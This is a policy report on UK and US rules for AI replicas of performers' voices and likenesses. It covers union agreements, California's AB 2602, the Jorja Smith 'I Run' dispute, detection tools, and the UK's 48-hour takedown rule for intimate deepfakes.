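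The dispute is now mostly about whether the company may copy the old recordings, because UK law does not generally require permission to imitate a voice. If a new right required consent for every replica, companies would have a reason to search their archives for anything resembling consent. Creators' representatives told the government's working groups that some companies already rely on old contracts in this way.

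The March report gives some support to those representatives' complaint that performers have too little bargaining power. The UK government had "anecdotal evidence" that recording artists often transfer their rights over recordings to the producer or director. A star's agent can get a broad clause removed, but a newcomer who tries may lose the part to someone who signs. Individual negotiation is therefore unlikely to protect the performers with the least power.

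Lawmakers and unions can deal with old clauses by applying rules based on the date of the new use instead of the date of the contract. In its video game negotiations, SAG-AFTRA (2025) proposed rules for all new replicas "regardless of when the underlying performances were rendered", which would have covered those made from old recordings. The employers proposed different wording.

California took a similar approach in AB 2602, which applies to new performances by a replica recorded from 1 January 2025. It makes a contract clause unenforceable if three conditions all hold: the clause lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had no suitable representation. A vague clause can therefore be enforceable if the performer's lawyer negotiated the replica rights and the performer signed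 clearly stated commercial terms, or if the performer's union has an agreement that expressly addresses replicas.

The Act protects performers who sign without a lawyer or union, who need protection most. For other performers, it relies on the lawyer or union to have obtained reasonable terms, which a lawyer for an unknown actor may not have managed to do. The Act doesn't set a minimum fee or require consent to AI training.

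### Equity's negotiations with Pact

In Britain, Equity negotiates performers' minimum pay and conditions with the producers' group Pact. Their existing agreements had no explicit AI clauses. Equity wanted rules on replicas and on *synthetic performers*, which are artificial characters that don't copy a particular person. It also wanted to require performers' consent before anyone trained AI on their work.

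*Actors vote for strike action over AI concerns* reports that after 18 months of talks the two sides had made progress on replicas and synthetic performers but not on training. In an open letter quoted by Creamer in *Actors call on Pact for AI protections*, actors called training a "red line" and said they would refuse any deal without key protections on it. They also complained that they didn't know how productions stored their scans and data. Rumney (2025) told Pact's members in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI* that the talks had been constructive. Pact also said most productions didn't scan their casts, according to Particle.news' *UK Actors Vote Overwhelmingly to Refuse On-Set Digital Scans*.

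In December 2025 Equity asked members whether they were "prepared to refuse" digital scanning on set to win adequate protection against AI. The law firm Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV* reports that 99.6% of voters said yes. Turnout was 75.1% of 7,732 eligible actors, stunt performers and dancers, according to the trade publication IBC, so about 5,800 people voted and about two dozen said no.

The vote had no legal force, although some headlines called it a vote for strike action. Equity would have needed a further, statutory ballot before organising a refusal to be scanned. Members also risked nothing by saying they were "prepared" to refuse, and some might have hesitated with a job at stake. Still, the near-unanimous vote gave Pact good reason to take the threat seriously. By January Pact had improved its offer, and Equity was still threatening a statutory ballot, according to Sky News' *Actors'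 union offered better deal over AI protections* (2026).

The American agreement then gave Equity a benchmark. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* quotes the union's promise to "accept no less than the global industry standard". The same month, Equity members in Wales approved a deal for programmes made for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C (Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*). The deal requires informed consent before a producer digitally recreates or reuses a performance.

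Equity and Pact announced their own deal in mid-November 2026. According to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026), producers would need permission for each project instead of "blanket consent" and couldn't use a replica during a strike if that use required consent. They would also have to restrict access to replicas and pay performers for their use, according to a Guardian report summarised in EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), which notes that Equity's public summary doesn't give the details.

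The deal has no explicit protection against AI training, as Equity told its members. Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, nevertheless called the terms "the best AI provisions in the business" (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). That looks wrong on training, because the American agreement at least gives the union notice of some licences. The actors' letter had demanded much more than notice. On replicas, the British offer appears close to the American terms.

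Almost 8,000 members could vote on the whole package, which also included pay rises of 24% on the biggest films and 9% in television. Equity recommended that they accept it. A member who objected to the gap on training could reject it only by voting against the pay rises too. The ballot closed on 30 November, and no result was public by 5 December. If members accepted, the terms will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

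### An extra whose scan is wanted for a sequel

Suppose a film company pays a woman £150 for a day in the crowd at a music festival and scans her between takes. Two years later it wants to put her replica in the stands of a football stadium in the sequel. Her contract might have contained either of these invented clauses:

- **Broad:** The company may use the artist's image, voice and digital likeness for any purpose, in any medium, for ever.
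- **Specific:** The company may use the scan only in the festival scene of this film. Any other use, including AI training, requires new written consent and a new fee. The company will delete the scan three years after the film's release.

| | Broad clause | Specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium scene in the sequel | The company can go ahead without asking | The company must ask her |
| Giving her replica a line to speak | Probably allowed | The company must ask her |
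| Her total pay | £150 | £150 plus whatever she negotiates |
| Training a crowd generator | Probably allowed | The company must ask her |
| Keeping the scan | For ever | Three years, unless she agrees to more |

SAG-AFTRA's rules would give her much of the specific clause's protection regardless of her contract. Under the union's 2024 bulletin, performers give consent for each project "at the time of use", so the company would have to ask her again for the sequel. The exception is for principal performers in a planned series, such as a trilogy. When hiring them, the producer can ask for consent to use the replica in the later films, but must describe each use. This consent is generally valid only if the producer also employs the actor in the later film, so a studio can't use it to replace a living actor with the replica.

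Under AB 2602, she could challenge the broad clause if she had no lawyer or union. The company might reply that it would have hired a different extra for the stadium, so the replica didn't replace work she would have done herself. That reading would leave extras with very little protection, but the company could argue it from the Act's wording.

The British deal might not help an anonymous performer in a crowd scene, because Creamer describes it as covering featured artists and stunts. She would depend on her own contract, with data protection law as a possible fallback. The performers who are easiest to replace with replicas may therefore be outside the agreement that regulates replicas.

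### Flexibility for producers and consent for each use

Producers have a good case for flexibility within a single film. The actor may already be working abroad when an editor discovers that a character needs to turn her head or that a scene needs another line to make sense. If every small change needed a new signature, productions would lose time, and one actor could hold up a finished film to demand more money. The American exemption for scenes that stay substantially as scripted deals with much of this problem.

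Producers also want to save money, and the March report lists cheaper production among the benefits of replicas, along with new income for performers. It also acknowledges that performers often lose out when replicas are used in their place. If the sequel's stadium scene needed 200 extras for three days at £150 a day, reusing their old scans without paying them would save the company £90,000, and each extra would lose £450.

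Asking performers for consent to each later use gives them a better chance of sharing that saving. On the day of the scan, the extra doesn't know what the sequel will contain, and she may lose the job if she refuses. When she is asked about the sequel two years later, she can read a description of the scene and would lose only the new fee by refusing, so her consent means much more, even if the form is identical.

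Stricter consent rules might protect performers' likenesses but not their jobs, unless there are also limits on synthetic performers. The rules could encourage producers to invent a crowd instead of replicating real extras. They wouldn't need anybody's consent, and the extras would get neither work nor a licence fee. SAG-AFTRA tried to limit this in 2026. Producers agreed that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", and the union can seek damages above an actor's ordinary pay if producers break the agreement.

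Requiring performers' permission for each film, while giving producers some freedom to edit within it, seems a fair compromise. Both the American agreement and the reported British deal roughly do this. A producer who plans a trilogy can describe it at the start, and contacting performers again costs little compared with hiring them.

### What a statute could add to a union agreement

A statute could protect people whom no union agreement covers. They might include an extra in a stadium scene, a voice actor recording for a software company, or a teacher in a training video. A statute could also set rules for old contracts, which a union can change only with the employers' consent, and it wouldn't expire in 2029.

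The greatest difference would concern people outside the contract, which limits the company that signed it but normally doesn't bind someone who steals the scan or buys the files without taking over the contract. SAG-AFTRA told American performers in a bulletin that state publicity laws would help them against such people. British performers have no equivalent laws, which may be why Equity (2026) called for personality rights in September while it was still negotiating with Pact.

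Unions are better placed than Parliament to set pay rates, notice periods and rules for new techniques, since they renegotiate every few years and know how productions work. A British statute could leave those details to them, as California's AB 2602 partly does. But AB 2602 exempts contracts covered by any union agreement that expressly addresses replicas, even if the agreement's terms are poor. Parliament could instead require every contract to describe each use specifically, and let unions improve on that minimum but not waive it.

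## How unauthorised replicas are found and removed

A contract doesn't help against a stranger who clones a voice and uploads the result. The person copied could sue, but they usually want the replica taken down first, and the quickest way is to ask the platform. UK law sets a deadline for platforms to remove sexual images, but gives them much more discretion over songs and advertisements.

### A song that sounded like Jorja Smith

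In October 2025 a dance track called "I Run" went viral on TikTok. The English producer Harrison Walker had released it under the name Haven, and many fans thought the singer was the British star Jorja Smith. Smith posted a video saying it wasn't her, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025). She hadn't needed software to find a song this popular. Townsend (2025) reported in *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* that it had 1.95 billion views across 503,000 TikTok videos.

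According to the law firm CMS (2026), the music distributor The Orchard and the record industry bodies RIAA and IFPI sent takedown notices. UK law generally protects a host that doesn't know it is storing unlawful material, but a host that learns of it must act promptly to keep that protection, so a notice puts pressure on the platform. TikTok and the streaming services removed the song around 14 November. Complex reports that "dozens" of notices kept it off the US chart. Townsend says streaming services removed it several times, so it must have reappeared in between.

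Smith's label, FAMM, alleged that Walker had used AI to sound like her, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track*. Walker disputed this, saying he had sung the track himself and used Suno, an AI music generator, to turn his voice into a woman's, as Complete Music Update reports. He and his co-producer denied using Smith's voice as a reference. No court is known to have ruled on the dispute.

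According to the notices, the song breached copyright by "impersonating" Smith, but UK copyright doesn't protect a voice. The services also had their own rules against impersonation, which gave Smith a remedy she might not have had in law. But if Walker's account is true, the services removed a song for sounding like someone more famous when it hadn't copied anyone.

Walker re-recorded the vocal with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and released the song again. FAMM still wanted a share of the royalties. It also asked whether an AI model trained on Smith's music had written the melody and lyrics, in which case FAMM would claim part of the song's copyright.

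### How many clones the record labels report

Few cloned songs become well known enough for fans to alert the singer. The March report gives a figure, from Warner Music and Sony Music, of several thousand clones. Sony's own submission to the same consultation gave a far higher figure of more than 75,000 takedown requests, according to Music Week's *Sony Music reveals it has taken down more than 75,000 generative AI*. By March 2026 Sony's total had reached 135,000, according to Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*.

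The figures may count different things, since one song can need a separate request for each service. The number of requests also doesn't show how many songs were removed. An increase of 60,000 in about a year means Sony sent an average of more than 160 requests a day. MusicRadar reports that the company had to search for the clones manually and thought it had found only a small percentage of them. Singers without a large label have nobody to do this work for them.

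### How software recognises a face or voice

The oldest matching systems look for copies of known files. YouTube's Content ID, for example, compares uploads with recordings supplied by copyright owners, so it misses new songs in cloned voices. Finding those songs requires software that recognises the person being imitated.

A typical face-matching system finds each face in a video and uses a neural network to convert it into a list of a few hundred numbers, called an *embedding*. Developers train the network to give similar lists for pictures of the same person, even in different lighting. The system then compares the new list, a, with one made from a reference picture, b:

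similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line adjusts for the overall size of the numbers, so that the highest possible score is 1. The system reports a match when the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it would catch a clear deepfake scoring 0.8 but miss a blurred one scoring 0.5. The person's sister might score 0.65 and cause a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would catch the blurred fake but also flag more strangers.

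Even a very low error rate matters on a large platform. If the software wrongly matched one face in a million and checked ten million new faces a day, each person it protected would get about ten false alarms daily.

A match shows whose face is in the video, but not whether AI made it. The system has to judge that separately, and it has the same difficulties as any other AI detector. YouTube warned early users that its tool "may display videos featuring your actual face", according to Techyes' *Youtube ai likeness detection deepfake*.

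Voice matching works in much the same way, using embeddings of short stretches of sound. Backing music and heavy audio effects make it harder, and some people naturally sound alike. For "I Run", a high score would have confirmed the resemblance fans already heard, but it wouldn't have shown whether Walker copied Smith.

### A fake video on YouTube

If a former pupil posts a realistic AI video on YouTube of a primary school teacher insulting her class, YouTube's likeness detection tool could find it, but only if the teacher has enrolled. YouTube began testing the tool with celebrities in 2024 and extended it to a pilot group of politicians and journalists in March 2026. Since 17 May, any adult who owns or manages a YouTube channel has been able to use it, according to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026*.

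Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) explains that the teacher must submit government ID and a video selfie to enrol. AIR Media-Tech says YouTube keeps this data for up to three years after her last login and promises not to train its generative AI on it. The tool also has to scan the faces of people who haven't enrolled, but PPC Land reports that YouTube discards their data as soon as it has checked for a match. Few teachers are likely to submit ID and a face scan in case somebody fakes them one day, so she will probably hear about the video from a parent rather than through the tool.

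If she has enrolled, she sees a list of matching videos with their titles, channels, view counts and dialogue, according to MacRumors (2025). She can request a video's removal if it imitates her or reuses footage she owns. The tool doesn't recognise voices, so it would miss a clone of her voice played over a picture of the school. She could still complain about the clone under YouTube's privacy process, which covers imitated voices, but she would have to find it herself.

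YouTube then decides whether the video breaks its privacy rules. It considers whether the content is realistic, whether it has an AI label and whether viewers could identify the person, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*. It also makes exceptions for parody and satire. The teacher has a strong case, though the pupil could weaken it by adding a label or calling the video a joke. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* warns that "detection does not guarantee removal".

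If YouTube removes the video and the pupil uploads it again, the tool should find the new copy, because it searches for her face rather than a particular file. It can't search TikTok or a school group chat, so she would have to start again there.

YouTube executive Amjad Hanif said that creators see many matches but the number of removal requests is "really, really low", because most of the videos are fairly harmless (reported in Techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*). Creators may enjoy the attention more than a teacher would. No published figures show how many requests YouTube grants, how long it takes or how often its matching fails.

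### Sexual images and the 48-hour rule

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, which the Act defines as content that amounts to a criminal offence. Platforms must have proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, and to remove that content swiftly once the platform knows about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

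Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, including a deepfake, was already a crime in England and Wales. Since 6 February 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has also been a crime to create such a deepfake without consent or to ask someone else to create one, so the person shown can now go to the police before anyone shares the image.

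The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added a deadline, in force since 29 June. Platforms must remove an intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours after a valid report. They must also remove anything they identify as the same or substantially the same. Search engines have a similar duty. A company commits a crime if it fails, without a reasonable excuse, to comply with a formal Ofcom order to meet these requirements.

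*Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images* (Ferguson, 2026) reported on 25 November that Ofcom was consulting on the 48-hour rule. The rule is already law. In September Ofcom had promised to consult on updating its codes of practice, which tell companies how to comply.

Since 30 September those codes have also recommended that certain services use *hash matching*, which compares new uploads with fingerprints of known images. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends a database at least as good as StopNCII, which holds fingerprints of intimate images shared without consent. With hash matching, the person in the image doesn't have to report every copy, but it doesn't detect new deepfakes.

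By late October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and begun investigating the providers of two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII's system. Others had blocked UK visitors, which stops people in the UK from seeing the images but leaves them online elsewhere.

The Crime and Policing Act will also let courts order offenders to delete intimate images, but that part isn't in force yet.

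### Replicas that these rules leave out

The table shows how the rules apply to different replicas.

| Replica | Is it a crime? | What must the platform do? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of an adult | Yes, to make, request or share without consent | Remove it within 48 hours of a valid report |
| AI-generated child abuse image | Yes, to make, possess or share | Prevent access and remove it swiftly |
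| Celebrity deepfake promoting an investment scam | Usually, as fraud | Remove it swiftly; rules for paid advertisements are still in draft |
| Cloned voice advertising a genuine mattress | Usually not | Nothing specific |
| New song in a cloned voice | Usually not | Nothing specific |
| Fake video of a teacher insulting her class | Only if it amounts to harassment or another offence | Nothing specific unless it is a crime |

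Ofcom announced stronger measures against child abuse images on 16 November (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). Progress on scam advertisements has been slower. The draft codes cover only paid advertising on the largest services, and Ofcom expects to finish them by mid-2027, according to PPC Land. In May the consumer groups Which? and MoneySavingExpert asked the government to make Ofcom move faster. MoneySavingExpert (2026) contrasted the delay with ministers' quick response to sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

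For the last three replicas in the table, the person copied depends mainly on the platform's own policy and the civil claims available under existing law. If Spotify changed its impersonation rules, a singer would have no regulator to complain to.

### Whether the user, the toolmaker or the platform should be liable

The user is the obvious person to hold responsible, because they choose whom to copy and what the replica says, and they know whether they asked permission. But users can be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and suing them one at a time would do little about the clones Sony reports.

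Toolmakers can prevent many replicas at once, for example by requiring proof that a voice belongs to the customer. They also make money from the tool. But a general voice generator has many lawful uses, and its developer can't tell whether a customer has an actor's permission. If Walker's account of "I Run" is right, he asked Suno for a soulful female voice, not for Smith's, so it would be hard to say what Suno should have refused.

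Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, it has been a crime since 29 June to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied for that use. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Company directors can also be guilty if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. A website that unknowingly hosts such a tool is not liable if it removes the tool promptly after finding out.

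The Act also created an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child abuse images. These models often reproduce the likeness of real children, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether this offence is in force yet.

The reasonable-steps defence would be a good starting point for voice cloning. It would protect a developer that checks consent and acts on complaints, but not one that advertises celebrity voices without checking consent. The defence would be harder to apply to a model that people download and run themselves, because the developer cannot see how they use it.

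Platforms are easier to find than users, control how far a replica spreads, and are the only party that can remove it quickly. But they know even less than the toolmaker about whether the person being replicated agreed. A duty to act on a clear notice seems fair, but liability from the moment of upload would push platforms to block anything that sounded like a famous singer.

Some AI services fall outside the Online Safety Act. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if its users can interact with each other, it searches multiple websites or databases, or it generates pornography. When people used Grok to make sexualised images, Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI, which provided the chatbot, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. Ministers can now extend the Act to AI services by regulation.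 Unless they publish draft regulations first, they must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026.

### How fast removal could suppress parody

A platform risks a fine or a lawsuit if it leaves up an unlawful replica, but usually only an annoyed user if it removes a lawful joke. If it considers the first mistake ten times as bad as the second, its best policy is to remove anything with more than a one in eleven (9%) chance of being unlawful, even though most of what it removes near that threshold will be lawful. A short deadline makes this worse because reviewers have less time to check each post.

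The 48-hour rule probably does little harm to satire, which rarely relies on realistic fake nudes, but its safeguards are relevant to any wider law. The person reporting an image must give contact details and declare in good faith that they are the person shown or are acting for them. The platform can refuse if it thinks the image isn't covered or the report comes from anyone else. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that ministers can also add requirements, such as particular evidence, to prevent misuse.

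These safeguards mostly prevent false reports, and would do less to protect a comedian whose sketch used a replica of the chancellor. The chancellor could truthfully declare that the video showed him and that he hadn't agreed to it. The dispute would be about whether the sketch was parody, and the platform would have heard only the chancellor's side. The 48-hour law also gives people who report images a fast complaints procedure, but doesn't give one to the people who posted them.

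A law on replicas could let the uploader reply before a platform removes the content, except where it is sexual or an obvious scam. Waiting could be harmful, because a false video of a candidate could do most of its damage in the two days before an election. A platform might therefore stop recommending a disputed video while it waits, which would limit the harm without deleting a lawful joke. The law could also penalise people who knowingly send false notices and require platforms to restore videos they removed by mistake.

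Automatic blocking of copies needs particular care. If a broadcaster shows a fake video to debunk it, matching software may treat the news report as another copy of the fake.

### Who would enforce a new right

The March report proposed no new regulator for AI and copyright, so an existing body would have to enforce a replica right. The courts would decide disputes between individuals, but many performers can't afford to sue. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told the consultation that "a combination of different approaches may need to be considered", which doesn't suggest that it wants to enforce the right alone.

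Ofcom already supervises the platforms, but its powers over illegal content depend on criminal offences. If Parliament created a civil right over voice and likeness, a song that infringed it wouldn't be illegal content under the Online Safety Act. The new power to bring AI services under the Act has the same limit, so ministers couldn't use it to regulate cloned songs. Parliament would have to give Ofcom a separate duty to deal with them.

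Even then, Ofcom mainly checks whether a company's systems work and doesn't settle individual complaints. It could fine a streaming service that ignored thousands of notices, but it wouldn't decide whether "I Run" copied Jorja Smith. Parliament could give that decision to a low-cost tribunal that could order removal. The tribunal would need experts who could compare voices, and a way to make Suno or Walker disclose how they made the track.
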